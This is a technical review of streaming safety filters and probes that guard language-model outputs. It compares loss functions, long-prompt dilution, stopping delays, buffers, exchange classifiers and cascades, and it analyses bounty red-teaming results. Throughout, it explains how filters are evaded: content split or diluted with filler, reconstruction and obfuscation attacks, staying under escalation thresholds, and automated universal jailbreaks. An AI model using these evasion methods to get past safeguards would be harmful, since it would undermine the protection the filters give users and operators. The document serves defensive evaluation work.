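| True label of the exchange | Loss with equal weights | Loss with softmax weights |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 3.7 | 0.03 |
| Harmless | 0.38 | 4.0 |

For the harmful exchange, these scores are good because they are low during the opening and high once the harm appears. Equal weights would penalise the probe heavily for the low scores in the opening, while softmax weights almost ignore them. If the whole exchange is harmless, the 10 high windows are false alarms, and softmax weights penalise them very heavily. This matches how a streaming filter works, since one false alarm is enough to cut off the rest of the response.

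The researchers considered weighting each window by the absolute value of its score. This would give a confident "harmless" score in the opening a large weight, and so penalise the probe for scoring the opening correctly.

They also tested a loss based on the highest probability so far, which likewise resembles a filter that stops at the first alarm. It sometimes trained poorly because only the highest-scoring position affected each update. A version that introduced the maximum gradually also performed worse than the softmax-weighted loss with smoothing. Smoothing and softmax weighting each reduced attack success rates, and using both reduced them most.

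With this training, the probe can give a low score to an early piece of split content that looks harmless, as long as it gives a high score later, when other text reveals what the piece is for. The filter then depends on the later tokens to detect the harm. If the evidence in them is faint or surrounded by filler, smoothing may keep the score below the threshold, and the low early scores won't help raise it.

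### A harmful request in a very long prompt

Kramár and colleagues at Google DeepMind compared many of these rules on prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash. Their probes monitored only inputs, to detect requests for help with cyberattacks.

For the long-context test, the researchers put harmful requests into very long prompts full of harmless code. They placed the requests at the start, at the end, or just before the last code repository. A matching set of 812 harmless prompts averaged more than 900,000 tokens. Except where noted in the table, the researchers trained the probes only on much shorter prompts.

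| Rule | Long-context attacks missed | Harmless long prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 99.13% | 0.5% |
| Exponential moving average, $\alpha = 0.5$ | 1.73% | 13.55% |
| Attention | 87.88% | 0.0% |
| Attention, also trained on long prompts | 1.34% | 1.17% |
| Attention in training, MultiMax in use | 0.0% | 43.97% |
| MultiMax | 0.4% | 7.76% |
| MultiMax with 20 heads | 0.0% | 82.14% |
| Selected probe (attention within 10-token windows, then the maximum) | 3.03% | 1.23% |

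In two comparisons, the researchers changed the combining rule after training, which comes close to isolating its effect. Switching from a mean to a moving average cut misses from 99.13% to 1.73% but raised false alarms from 0.5% to 13.55%. Switching from attention to MultiMax eliminated misses but raised false alarms from zero to 43.97%.

The mean fails because the harmful tokens are diluted. A 100-token request is about 1/9,000 of a 900,000-token prompt. The attention probe's failure is less obvious because the probe can give harmful tokens much larger weights. Suppose the weights are a softmax of the token scores, 16 tokens score +6, and all the others score −2. In a 160-token text, the weighted average is nearly 6. In a 900,000-token text, it is about −1.6 because the harmless tokens together have most of the weight, even though each has very little.

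The paper describes attention weighting as prone to false alarms on long prompts, but in its results the method had no false alarms and a very high miss rate.

Maximum-based rules instead raise more false alarms as prompts get longer. Suppose each harmless token independently has a one-in-a-million chance of scoring above the threshold. A 1,000-token prompt then triggers a false alarm 0.1% of the time, and a 900,000-token prompt 59% of the time. The researchers set their thresholds on data that contained no long prompts, so they didn't correct for length. The lack of correction probably explains much of the 82.14% false positive rate. A higher threshold for long prompts would reduce that rate but would also miss more attacks.

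The selected probe avoids both extremes by limiting attention to short windows. With $a_j = e^{m_j}$, its score is

$$\max_t \frac{\sum_{j=t-9}^{t} a_j z_j}{\sum_{j=t-9}^{t} a_j}.$$

Harmless code elsewhere in the prompt can't lower the average inside the window that contains the request. The learned weights determine how the rule would treat spread-out evidence. If they are nearly equal, the rule behaves like a rolling mean and can miss high-scoring tokens that are ten tokens apart. If they strongly favour high-scoring tokens, it behaves more like a maximum, so it catches those tokens but is more likely to be triggered by stray ones.

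The 3.03% figure also depends on how the researchers weighted misses against false alarms, because they selected thresholds by minimising a weighted sum of the two. When they gave misses one-fifth of that weight, the selected probe flagged 0.37% of harmless long prompts but missed 9.96% of the attacks.

No rule was best on every test. The moving-average probe missed 5.41% of multi-turn attacks, compared with 26.25% for the selected probe, but it flagged 75.41% of harmless multi-turn conversations about security. Training the attention probe on long prompts showed that better training data can also fix a rule's weakness, though this training requires far more resources.

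Every long-context attack in the study placed one intact request inside a large amount of other text. The results therefore show that the selected probe can find a short harmful passage in a long prompt. They don't show whether it would find the same request split into pieces and scattered through the code, where no 10-token window contains much of it.

### Evidence from several windows

He and colleagues focus on the opposite error, flagging harmless text. They argue that softmax weighting and maximum-based rules make a probe more likely to rely on a few alarming words, so that it flags biologists and chemists for using ordinary technical terms. Two members of the team, Hoagy Cunningham and Jerry Wei, also worked on *Constitutional Classifiers++*.

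The method changes training in two ways. The first is the top-$K$ rule, which averages the scores of the eight highest-scoring 16-token windows in each exchange and compares the average with the label. A harmless exchange therefore needs low scores even in those eight windows.

The second change is a penalty on uneven scores. It gives each window a weight $p_t = \sigma(\bar{z}_t/\tau_s)$, which is close to 1 for a high score and close to 0 for a low one. If $\mu$ is the weighted mean of the window scores, the penalty is, apart from a tiny constant that prevents division by zero,

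$$\frac{\sum_t p_t(\bar{z}_t - \mu)^2}{\sum_t p_t}.$$

The penalty is a weighted variance, so a sharp peak in otherwise even scores increases it. It applies only to harmless examples. In a harmful exchange, evidence can appear in separate places, such as a request near the start and details much later, and penalizing uneven scores could suppress that evidence.

The researchers tested the method on Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3 8B and Gemma 2 9B. They retrained versions of the earlier probes on the same models, so the comparison covers training methods and rules for combining scores, not the systems that Anthropic and Google run. One biology test used about 7,000 attack exchanges from Cunningham and colleagues and 11,000 harmless conversations. The other used an in-house set of biology conversations, some of which violated policy.

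At a false positive rate of 1%, the new method's recall was 35.55% higher in relative terms than that of a strong streaming baseline. A gain of that size would, for example, raise a recall of 60% to about 81%. The baseline already ranked a random harmful exchange above a random harmless one 97.40% of the time, and the new method raised this to 98.21%. Recall improved much more than ranking did, so an overall ranking score is a poor guide to performance at the low false positive rates that a real filter needs.

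To see which change mattered, the researchers used a score that averages recall over false positive rates from 0.1% to 10%, with more emphasis on the low end. Higher is better, and these are the results for Llama 3.1 8B:

| Training method | Biology | Chemistry |
|---|---|---|
| Rolling attention with maximum, from Kramár and colleagues | 56.50 | 70.11 |
| Softmax-weighted windows, from Cunningham and colleagues | 65.35 | 78.93 |
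| Top-$K$ windows | 78.83 | 80.96 |
| Top-$K$ windows, penalty on harmless examples | 82.15 | 81.68 |

In biology, the top-$K$ rule accounts for most of the improvement. The chemistry gain is small compared with the variation between training runs, whose standard deviation exceeded 2.5 points for the top-$K$ versions. Applying the penalty to harmful examples as well lowered the chemistry score to 80.95, which is consistent with the researchers' reason for leaving those examples out. Eight windows worked better than four or 16.

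The new method reduced keyword errors but did not eliminate them. The researchers wrote a separate test of 448 harmless prompts in which 64 alarming biological terms appeared in contexts such as crossword clues, translations and typo corrections. Every probe and a fine-tuned classifier did worse on this test than on the main ones. The new method beat softmax-weighted windows by 1.53 points on Llama and 2.66 on Qwen. Most of the probes, including the new one, also flagged conversations about strategy in a video game about spreading a disease.

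The advantage was smaller outside biology and chemistry. On general high-stakes conversations, rules that read the whole text before deciding often did better. Those conversations averaged about 300 tokens, compared with about 3,000 in the biology and chemistry sets. The researchers suggest that short texts give a streaming probe less sustained evidence.

### Could a demand for agreement help an attacker?

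A rule that requires several windows to agree seems easier to evade by spreading harmful content thinly through a response. A piece of harmful content surrounded by harmless text can look like an isolated keyword, which He et al. train the probe to discount.

The top-$K$ formula is less strict than its description suggests, because high scores in eight windows don't have to mean evidence in eight different places. A 16-token window ends at every token, so neighbouring windows share 15 of their 16 tokens. One very high-scoring token in the middle of a text raises 16 windows by the same amount, and the average of the best eight then equals the best one. This is why the top-8 rule and the maximum of rolling means give the same scores for the spread-out and stray tokens in the 160-token example.

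The top-$K$ rule also applies only in training. When the probe is in use, the researchers smooth its scores with an exponential moving average at $\alpha = 0.1$, so any disadvantage for sparse evidence must come from that average or from the token scores the probe has learned. The average can miss sparse evidence, since it reaches only −0.8 when one token in ten scores +6. But the researchers found that larger values of $\alpha$, which react more to single tokens, made detection worse on both the biology and chemistry tests.

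The effect on learned scores is harder to predict. Although the variance penalty applied only to harmless examples, scores also became more even within harmful exchanges. The researchers consider this a benefit because most tokens in a harmful exchange are harmless and the old peaks were exaggerated. But it could also make a short, isolated piece of harmful content harder to detect, and their results don't distinguish between these possibilities.

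The paper doesn't test an attacker who exploits the rule. It acknowledges that someone could dilute the evidence with harmless text, or write so that the probe's scores stay smooth and low, and it describes its evaluation as largely static. The biology data includes reconstruction attacks, so the gain in recall isn't limited to harmful text in one block. But the paper doesn't report how recall varies with how widely the evidence is spread. A direct test would keep the harmful content the same, increase the distance between its pieces, and measure recall at a fixed false positive rate.

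## Does the filter stop a response early enough?

A streaming filter can classify a response correctly and still fail, because the user reads the text as the model writes it. If the filter flags the response only in the last paragraph, the user already has everything above it. *HaloGuard 2.0* (Lenin, Sangameswaran and S, 2026) describes two timing errors that streaming adds to the usual ones. The filter can stop a response near its opening when the rest would have stayed harmless, or it can stop a response after the user has already seen harmful text.

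### Too soon or too late

Filters stop too soon because many openings are ambiguous, as in the earlier example of two exchanges that begin with the same chemistry question.

In its *SingProbe Technical Report* (2026), the Sing Team at the Chinese company Ant Group tested how well the opening of a response predicts whether the rest will be harmful. The team took 500 prompts, each paired with a harmless opening to a response, and recorded its probe's score at the end of the opening. The model then continued each opening eight times, and a separate safety classifier judged the results. About 2% of the continuations became harmful in the group with the lowest probe scores, compared with 43% in the group with the highest.

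The score therefore predicts later harm, but a filter that stopped every opening in the highest group would be wrong more than half the time. It would probably do worse on ordinary traffic, because 350 of the 500 openings came from responses that had originally turned harmful.

A filter is more likely to stop a response too late when evidence of harm accumulates slowly. Suppose a filter adds up evidence and stops the response when the total reaches 10, and every token after the harm begins adds the same amount. The system either shows each token immediately or holds back the latest 50 tokens in a buffer.

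| Evidence per token | Harmful tokens shown without a buffer | Harmful tokens shown with a 50-token buffer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 0 |
| 0.2 | 50 | 0 |
| 0.05 | 200 | 150 |

In the last row, the user reads 150 tokens of harmful text despite the buffer, and those tokens contain three-quarters of the evidence needed to trigger the alarm. Harmless filler that lowers the total, or smoothing that lets old scores fade, would delay the alarm further or prevent it. A lower threshold would trigger the alarm sooner but also stop more of the ambiguous openings.

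### Holding text back

An operator can avoid late stops by holding back the whole response until the filter has checked it. This also resolves ambiguous openings, because the filter checks them together with the ending. However, the user has to wait longer. In a timing test in *ADTGuard* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2026), a model with 8 billion parameters took about 19 seconds to write 1,024 tokens. At that speed, a user would wait about 19 seconds for any text if the system held back the whole response, and about one second if it held back 50 tokens. With the 50-token buffer, text would appear at the normal rate after the initial delay.

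ADTGuard uses the shortest possible buffer. It withholds each token until the filter has scored it, so the user never sees the token that triggers the alarm. The buffer added about 12% to total response time in the same test. The user still sees any harmful tokens that scored below the threshold before the alarm.

Lenin and colleagues recommend a short buffer for operators who can't accept any leak on the most severe topics. The buffer has to be at least as long as the gap between the start of the harmful content and the alarm, but a writer who spreads that content out can lengthen the gap.

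A software error in the tests of the 2025 Constitutional Classifiers prototype sent testers up to 128 more tokens after the output classifier had flagged a response. This short leak was enough to make one tester's report look like a universal jailbreak until Sharma and colleagues traced it to the error.

### What the 1.17% figure counts

Sharma and colleagues ran most of their automated tests on complete responses, which can't show whether the filter stops a response too late. They therefore added a truncation test of the later, chemical-weapons version of their system, which blocked 96.70% of 10,000 responses to jailbreak attempts. When only the output classifier had blocked an attempt, the researchers cut the response at the token whose score first crossed the threshold, leaving the text a user would have seen.

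A language model then compared each cut response with an answer to the same question from a model without refusal training. It rated 117 of the cut responses harmful, or 1.17% of the 10,000 attempts.

The 1.17% is a share of all 10,000 attempts, including those the input classifier blocked before the user could see any output and the 330 that the system never blocked. The share of the output classifier's stops that came too late is therefore higher. Calculating that share requires the number of attempts that only the output classifier blocked, which the researchers don't give with the result. It would be about 6% if there were 2,000 such attempts and about 23% if there were 500. If the grader was right, harmful text reached the user in at most about 4.5% of all attempts, counting the 117 late stops and the 330 unblocked attempts.

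The grader also judged each cut-off response as an answer to the harmful question, so a fragment that gave one useful detail could count as harmless. This matters if an attacker collects fragments over many turns.

The classifier estimates how harmful the complete response will be, so it can stop the response before any harmful text appears. This could also lead it to stop harmless responses, but a test on jailbreak attempts doesn't measure how often that happens.

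### Labelling the start of the harm

To measure a filter's delay, researchers need to know where the harm begins, but most safety datasets have only one label for each response. In *From Judgment to Interference*, Li, Sheng and colleagues (2025) built FineHarm, a set of about 29,000 prompts and responses with a label for every token.

To label individual words as harmful or harmless, the researchers first compared the word probabilities of an uncensored and a safety-trained version of the same model, then asked a strong model to pick out harmful words. After checking the results by hand, they concluded that neither method worked. They settled on a heuristic in which a language model labels each sentence, and every noun, verb and adjective in a harmful sentence counts as harmful. All other words count as harmless.

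Li and colleagues trained a streaming filter on these labels. It read 18% of a response on average and performed about as well as filters that read the whole response, with an F1 score above 0.95. F1 combines recall with the share of flags that are correct, and a perfect score is 1.

The 18% is measured from the start of the response, not the start of the harm, so the average doesn't show how much harmful text the user read before the filter stopped the response. FineHarm's harmful responses average about 416 words, and 18% of that is 75 words. If the filter stops a response there, the user has read mostly harmful text if the harm begins in the first sentence, but none if it begins at word 200.

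The Sing Team examined FineHarm's labels by hand and found them very noisy. More fundamentally, it argues that harm often depends on how words combine, so a single token may have no stable label. The team also points out that most harmful responses in existing datasets turn harmful near the start, so a filter can appear fast just by reacting to the prompt.

The team's own benchmark, SingStreamBench, labels the sentence where harm begins in a response. A language model judges the first sentence, then the first two together, and so on until it judges the text harmful, and the last sentence added gets the label. The core set has 210 manually checked samples, and a larger version has 2,428. Some samples put background information or answers to harmless questions before the harmful part. Others are harmless throughout, such as refusals of harmful requests, and a filter should not flag them.

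The team reports two scores. Response-level AUC is the chance that a random harmful response has a higher peak score than a random harmless one. Token-level AUC is the chance that a random token from the harmful part of a response scores higher than a random token from harmless text. These are the results on the core set:

| Filter | Response-level AUC | Token-level AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard-Stream, 4 billion parameters, strict setting | 0.967 | 0.890 |
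| Probe trained with equal weight on every token | 0.968 | 0.918 |
| Probe trained with the method of Kelp, an earlier streaming filter | 0.994 | 0.909 |
| Probe trained with the softmax-weighted loss of Cunningham and colleagues | 0.988 | 0.953 |
| SingProbe | 0.992 | 0.960 |

The four probes share the same training data and guarded model, so the differences come from the training method. Kelp's method gave the best response-level score and the worst token-level score of the four, so a filter can be very good at recognising harmful responses but less good at locating the harm. SingProbe's lead over the softmax-weighted loss is too small to mean much, and on the larger set the softmax-weighted loss leads by 0.934 to 0.929.

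A filter can have a high token-level AUC and still raise the alarm late. Suppose every harmful passage is 200 tokens long, and the filter scores the first 20 tokens the same as harmless text but ranks the other 180 above all harmless tokens. The AUC is then 0.95, although the user has read 20 harmful tokens before the score rises. An operator choosing how many tokens to buffer needs to know how many tokens pass before the filter raises the alarm at a particular threshold.

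### Filters that judge only the prompt

Lenin and colleagues found that their filter had learned to react to the prompt. In its first training set, 97.8% of the harmful responses were harmful from the first token, so the filter could do well in training without using the response.

One experiment tested whether a filter was judging the response or the prompt. It used 332 prompts, each with one response that turned harmful partway through and one that stayed harmless. The filter correctly flagged only the harmful response in 13.9% of pairs. It flagged both responses in 45.8% and neither in 40.4%. On the harmful responses, its median first alarm came 40 tokens before the harm began. A test that gave credit for early alarms would have scored this filter highly, even though its decisions were based largely on the prompt.

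The researchers then trained a copy of the filter on 106,043 new responses, pairing harmful and harmless answers to the same prompt. About half of the harmful ones began with harmless text. In an early attempt, different models wrote the two answers in each pair. The filter's accuracy on the matched pairs rose to 88%, but its average F1 on six public benchmarks rose by only 0.16 points out of 100. The researchers think the filter had partly learned to tell the models' writing styles apart, so in the final set the same model wrote both answers.

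The released filter's weights are the average of the original's and the retrained copy's. Its F1 on the six benchmarks, which contain 12,347 responses, is 83.6, up from 72.8. That figure probably overstates the filter's performance somewhat, because the researchers designed the new training data partly around the filter's errors on those benchmarks.

Averaging also made the timing worse. In an earlier round, the retrained copy alone had an onset recall of 72.6%, compared with 47.6% for the average. The retrained copy had a lower benchmark F1, at 76.3 compared with 81.0, so a developer who chose by F1 would pick the average, which is worse at detecting harm partway through a response.

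Wei and colleagues' results show how the choice of metric can hide the opposite error. They tested ADTGuard on five benchmarks with 8,307 test responses, each labeled only as a whole. Their main metric, streaming F1, counts a response as flagged if the filter fires at any point. ADTGuard had the highest streaming F1 in 14 of 15 comparisons with other filters that read the guarded model's activations.

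This metric penalises a filter for stopping a harmless response, even if the score crosses the threshold only briefly. But, as Wei and colleagues acknowledge, it counts a harmful response as caught whether the alarm comes at the first token or the last.

They also compared two ways of training the filter, using a test set of 467 harmless and 533 harmful responses. The first treats every token of a harmful response as harmful. The second starts that way, then gradually lowers the targets for early tokens if the filter's score rises only later in the response.

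| Training targets | Harmless responses flagged | Harmful responses missed | F1 at the final token | Streaming F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every token harmful | 137 | 10 | 92.7 | 87.7 |
| Adjusted to the filter's scores | 38 | 31 | 93.7 | 93.6 |

The first filter stops 29% of the harmless responses, and the second stops 8%. Their F1 scores at the final token differ by only one point, because many of the first filter's false alarms disappear by the end of the response. In a live stream, those false alarms would already have cut off the answer. The second filter also misses three times as many harmful responses, so some of the drop in false alarms comes from flagging fewer responses overall.

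### Do the tests include split content?

None of these tests deliberately includes responses that are harmful only when several spans are read together, and FineHarm's construction tends to exclude them. Li and colleagues kept a harmful response only if the language model judged at least one of its sentences harmful, which reduced the number of harmful responses from 14,064 to 12,837. Some of the 1,227 removed responses may have been mislabeled, but this rule would also remove a response that is harmful only as a whole.

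SingStreamBench's labels are better suited to compositional harm because they can mark the sentence that completes something harmful, even if that sentence is harmless alone. However, its late-onset samples consist of harmless text added before an existing harmful response, which leaves the harmful part in one piece. Some of those existing responses may contain compositional harm, but the benchmark has no category for it.

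Lenin and colleagues' training data has the same limitation, because they generated the harmless opening and the harmful continuation separately so that they would know exactly where the harm began. Their filter also reads responses longer than its 2,048-token limit in two windows, one from the start and one from the end, so it may never score two pieces at opposite ends of a long response together.

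ADTGuard's training can represent harm that starts gradually. If the filter's score rises equally at two places in a harmful response, the adjusted target between them is 0.5. But the five benchmarks don't record how harmful content is distributed within a response, and the truncation test doesn't separate concentrated from scattered content, so the results don't show whether this helps.

A benchmark would need to measure the two forms of split content differently. With compositional harm, the filter is in time if it stops the response before the user sees the piece that completes the combination. Diluted content has no such point, because each piece may already be of some use, so the benchmark would need to measure how much of the content the user has received when the filter fires. In the earlier example of six spans that score 2 each, a running total with a threshold of 10 stops the response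 at the fifth span. A benchmark that checks only whether the filter fired would count that as a success, although the user has already received at least four of the six pieces.

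## What does a filter gain by reading the prompt and a longer context?

Some harmful responses look harmless to anyone who hasn't read the prompt. Anthropic addressed this weakness by replacing its separate input and output classifiers with an exchange classifier, which reads the prompt and response together. The new design seems harder to break, although the evidence comes from small counts. However, many classifiers become much worse at detecting a harmful passage as the harmless text around it grows.

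### Two ways past separate classifiers

Cunningham and colleagues found two kinds of attack that worked against the separate classifiers. In one, the reconstruction attack, the user gets a request past the input classifier by scattering pieces of it through harmless text for the model to reassemble. Each piece shows little evidence of harm, and many harmless puzzles and programming tasks also require a model to assemble pieces.

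In output obfuscation, the attacker gets the answer past the output classifier by having the model disguise it, for example with metaphors or innocuous names for sensitive things. Some disguises make sense only to a reader who has the prompt, but the researchers note that many others, such as standard text encodings, don't depend on the prompt. A classifier that misses those needs better training rather than more context. An attacker can also combine output obfuscation with a method that hides the request, so that one classifier misses the request and the other misses the answer.

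The log-likelihood ratio shows what the prompt adds. For a prompt $u$ and a response span $x$, the evidence of the pair is

$$\ln\frac{P(u, x \mid \text{harmful})}{P(u, x \mid \text{harmless})} = z(u) + z(x \mid u),$$

where $z(x \mid u)$ is the evidence in the span for a filter that has already read the prompt. Suppose a phrase occurs in 1% of harmful responses and 1% of harmless ones. An output classifier can assign it no evidence, because $\ln 1 = 0$. But suppose that after prompts that give the phrase a second meaning, it occurs in 60% of harmful responses and 3% of harmless ones. An exchange classifier can then assign it evidence of $\ln 20$, or about 3.

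### What the attacks cost the attacker

A model that has to decode a request and disguise its answer has less capacity left for answering the question. Cunningham and colleagues tested this with Claude Opus 4 on GPQA Diamond, an especially difficult subset of the GPQA science questions. The model answered 74.2% correctly without an attack, 32.3% under one attack and 49% under another.

The questions have four options, so guessing scores about 25%. The model kept only about 15% of its advantage over guessing under the first attack, but about 49% under the second. The researchers find this variation concerning because it suggests that attackers can develop methods that preserve more of the model's accuracy.

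Both attacks fragmented the request and disguised the output, but neither disguise depended on the prompt. The test therefore doesn't measure how much prompt-dependent disguises, the kind an exchange classifier is best placed to catch, reduce the model's performance. As in the decomposition experiment, the multiple-choice format may also understate the loss on procedures with many steps.

### How an exchange classifier reads a response

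An exchange classifier first scores the prompt alone, as an input classifier would. As the model writes, the classifier scores the response in batches of tokens, basing each score on the prompt and everything written so far.

The classifier caches its internal results for text it has already processed, so it doesn't have to process the whole exchange again for every batch. Suppose the prompt has 20,000 tokens and the model writes 1,000 more, which the classifier scores in batches of 50. With caching, the classifier processes each token once, for a total of 21,000. Without caching, it would process about 410,000.

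With caching, when later text shows what an early fragment is for, the classifier can raise only the later text's score. It doesn't revise the fragment's score. In the exclusive-or example, the first bit would still score 0, and only the second bit's score would reflect the evidence. This is enough for a streaming filter because it needs only one score above the threshold.

Reconstruction attacks often became detectable once the model began to respond. Cunningham and colleagues explain that the model tended to reassemble the fragments in ways that resembled ciphers, which their input classifiers had already learned to block. They could therefore use an existing input classifier as the exchange classifier, with no extra training. Detection would be harder if the model reassembled the request without writing it out and gave only a disguised answer, because the classifier would then have to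 connect that answer to fragments scattered through the prompt.

### A cheap filter in front of an expensive one

The exchange classifier used about 50% more compute than the separate classifiers, mainly because a larger model scored the output. To reduce this, the researchers built a cascade, in which a first filter that needs little compute scores all traffic and sends only suspicious exchanges to a more accurate one. A false alarm by the first filter uses some extra compute but doesn't interrupt the user, so its threshold for flagging an exchange can be much lower.

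In the first version, both filters were language models, and the first was about a third the size of the second. About 10% of traffic went on to the second filter. Total compute fell by a factor of 5.4 compared with the exchange classifier, but a newer, more efficient second filter would have cut it by a factor of 3 on its own, without the cascade. The first filter accounted for about 77% of the remaining compute because it processed all the traffic.

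The production system replaced that first filter with a probe. Its escalation rate is 5.5% and its flag rate is 0.05%, so it blocks fewer than one in a hundred escalated exchanges. Anthropic estimates that the system would add about 1% to the compute needed to run Claude Opus 4.

A cascade can help with diluted content, because evidence too faint to justify a block may still justify a closer look. In the earlier 160-token example, the slower moving average peaked at −0.8 for the spread-out content, and the blocking threshold was 0. An escalation threshold of −1 would send that response to the external classifier. If the classifier recognised the harm and scored it +4, the production system's weighting would give

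$$0.55 \times (-0.8) + 0.45 \times 4 = 1.36,$$

and the system would block the response. The harmless response with one stray high score peaked at −1.2, so it would pass without a second check.

But the external classifier only reads exchanges that the probe escalates. If the probe escalates 95% of attacks and the classifier blocks 98% of those, the cascade blocks about 93%. An attacker who adds enough filler to stay below the escalation threshold avoids the more accurate classifier entirely.

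Kramár and colleagues tested a different kind of cascade for Gemini. Their probe passes low-scoring prompts and blocks high-scoring ones, and a Gemini model classifies only the prompts in between. Sending about 8% of prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash gave a lower weighted error than either the probe or the Gemini model alone, although the uncertainty ranges overlap. If the probe gives a harmless user's prompt a high score, the cascade blocks it without the Gemini model checking it.

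### Do the red-teaming results show an improvement?

Cunningham and colleagues compared their systems through red-teaming, in which people attack a system to find its weaknesses. They offered bounties for a single strategy that would extract detailed answers to eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They classed a strategy as a high-risk vulnerability if it drew out answers to at least six of the questions with at least half the detail an unguarded model gives. A language model graded the answers.

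| System | Guarded model | Relative compute | Production traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 100 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | Claude Opus 4 | 150 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage cascade | Claude Opus 4 | 27.8 | 0.036% |
| Production system | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 3.5 | 0.050% |

The researchers' main measure of robustness is the number of high-risk vulnerabilities per query. These counts are small enough for chance to matter. A Poisson distribution describes how the count of rare, independent events varies by chance, and it gives a range of plausible rates for each system. For the single vulnerability in the production system, the upper end of the 95% interval is the expected count $\lambda$ at which one or fewer would turn up only 2.5% of the time:

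$$e^{-\lambda}(1+\lambda) = 0.025, \qquad \lambda \approx 5.57.$$

Over 198,000 queries, that is about 28 per million. The same method gives these intervals:

| System | High-risk vulnerabilities | Queries | Rate per million | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers | 13 | 695,000 | 18.7 | 10.0 to 32.0 |
| Exchange classifier | 2 | 226,000 | 8.8 | 1.1 to 32.0 |
| Two-stage cascade | 5 | 569,000 | 8.8 | 2.9 to 20.5 |
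| Production system | 1 | 198,000 | 5.1 | 0.1 to 28.1 |

The exchange classifier's rate is less than half that of the separate classifiers, but its interval is so wide that it may be no better. If the two were equally robust, chance would produce a difference at least this large in the exchange classifier's favour about 25% of the time. The corresponding probability is 11% for the cascade and 15% for the production system.

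Pooling the three newer systems, which all read the prompt and response together, gives stronger evidence for the exchange design. They had 8 vulnerabilities in 993,000 queries, and a difference that large from the separate classifiers would occur by chance about 4.5% of the time. The counts are too small to rank the three systems against one another.

Even these intervals are probably too narrow, because the calculation treats queries as independent. Red-teamers sent the production system 198,000 attempts in an estimated 1,736 hours, an average of one every 32 seconds. Many were probably small variations on earlier attempts, and one skilled person can find several of the vulnerabilities reported in a red-teaming programme.

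The test conditions also changed, and the systems guarded different models, as the first table shows. Cunningham and colleagues don't expect the difference in models to matter much, because earlier work found that robustness depended mainly on the classifiers. For the cascade and the production system, they also replaced four of the eight questions and gave participants the old questions with their grading rubrics. They raised the maximum bounty to $35,000, increased the rewards for universal attacks and reduced them for attacks that answered fewer questions. The extra help and higher rewards should make the newer systems look worse than they are, but the lower rewards for partial success could discourage people from submitting attacks that answer six or seven questions, which would make the systems look better.

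The exchange classifier refused about half as much traffic as the separate classifiers, so its lower vulnerability rate doesn't seem to come from blocking more. But the production system refused more traffic than the cascade, so any gain in robustness over the cascade may come partly from refusing more.

### Universal jailbreaks outside the bounty programme

Four of the 13 attacks on the separate classifiers drew answers to all eight questions with at least half the detail an unguarded model gives. They took an average of 27 hours to develop, by the participants' own estimates. One attack on the exchange classifier did the same and took 100 hours. No participant managed this against the cascade or the production system.

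That result depends on a strict definition of a universal jailbreak. Sharma and colleagues' older definition required success on most of the target questions. The production system's one high-risk vulnerability worked on at least six of eight, so it would arguably count as universal under that definition.

Cunningham and colleagues mention in a footnote that expert red-teamers outside the bounty programme found universal jailbreaks for the cascade, though they needed substantial effort and automated tools. The bounty results therefore show how the cascade held up against the programme's participants, who did less well than these better-equipped experts.

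In 2026, the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) reported developing a fully automated way to create universal jailbreaks against Constitutional Classifiers. The method requires only feedback on whether the system blocked each input. A low rate of vulnerabilities per query offers less protection when an attacker can automate the queries.

### What a longer context costs

A filter that reads more text needs training on long examples, which can be expensive. Kramár and colleagues found that adding prompts of up to a million tokens made training an attention probe 22 times as expensive. The activations for the full dataset didn't fit in the memory of the chips that trained the probe, so they had to keep moving data in and out.

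Training a probe on long prompts took more computing resources but improved overall accuracy only slightly. Its weighted test error was 2.38%, compared with 2.64% for the selected probe, which used short windows and trained only on shorter text. Long training examples might help a filter more when it has to connect distant pieces, but the long attacks in these tests were all intact requests.

False alarms also accumulate with length, as they did for the maximum-based rules. If each block has a 1 in 100,000 chance of a false alarm, 1,000 independent blocks have about a 1% chance of at least one, which is 20 times the production system's overall flag rate. The real figure would be lower because neighbouring blocks share a topic and much of their context, so false alarms tend to cluster in the same exchanges.

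To bring the total down to 0.05% in the independent case, the filter would need a false alarm rate of 1 in 2 million per block. With true log-likelihood ratios, a threshold of $h$ keeps the chance of a false alarm per block at or below $e^{-h}$, so the threshold would have to rise from about 11.5 to 14.5. A filter that adds up diluted spans worth 2 each would then need eight spans instead of six to trigger an alarm.

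The required threshold grows only with the logarithm of the length, so the increase is manageable in theory. But real classifiers sometimes give harmless text very high scores, and the threshold may have to rise much further to avoid flagging it.

### Do classifiers use distant text reliably?

A filter with a long scoring context can still use it poorly. Chen, Wu and Hu (2026), in *LongGuard*, tested 13 open safety classifiers, two of them in both a strict and a loose setting. They placed short harmful and harmless samples inside neutral Wikipedia text and varied the total length from 256 to 32,768 words. Recall on the harmful samples fell by an average of 50 percentage points between the shortest and longest texts.

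The results varied widely between classifiers:

| Classifier | Recall at 256 words | Recall at 32,768 words |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-SafeGuard, 20 billion parameters | 83.7% | 68.9% |
| PolyGuard, 7 billion | 91.9% | 50.3% |
| Qwen3Guard-Stream, 8 billion, strict | 84.6% | 18.4% |
| Llama Guard 3, 8 billion | 66.1% | 14.5% |
| WildGuard, 7 billion | 86.4% | 0.1% |

To separate the effect of harmless filler from the effect of length, the researchers also filled long texts with repeated copies of the harmful sample. Average recall fell from 85% to 68% with the repeated copies and from 76% to 25% with harmless filler, so most of the loss came from dilution by harmless text. When conversations, code or Chinese text replaced the Wikipedia text as filler, recall still fell by 33 to 41 points.

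Chen and colleagues traced the loss in six classifiers to attention, which a language model uses to weight earlier tokens. When reaching a verdict, a classifier gave the harmful sample three to five times less attention in the longest texts than in the shortest. The gap between its scores for "unsafe" and "safe" also shrank. The attention probe failed similarly on very long prompts. A longer scoring context can thus dilute evidence inside the classifier, before any rule combines its scores.

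One remedy is to cut the text into chunks of 64 to 512 words, score each chunk separately and flag the text if any chunk is unsafe. In one study, each classifier first scored the whole text and, only if it found nothing unsafe, scored chunks of a size chosen in advance for that text length. Across six classifiers and five benchmarks, this raised the main scores by an average of about 22 points but required processing more text.

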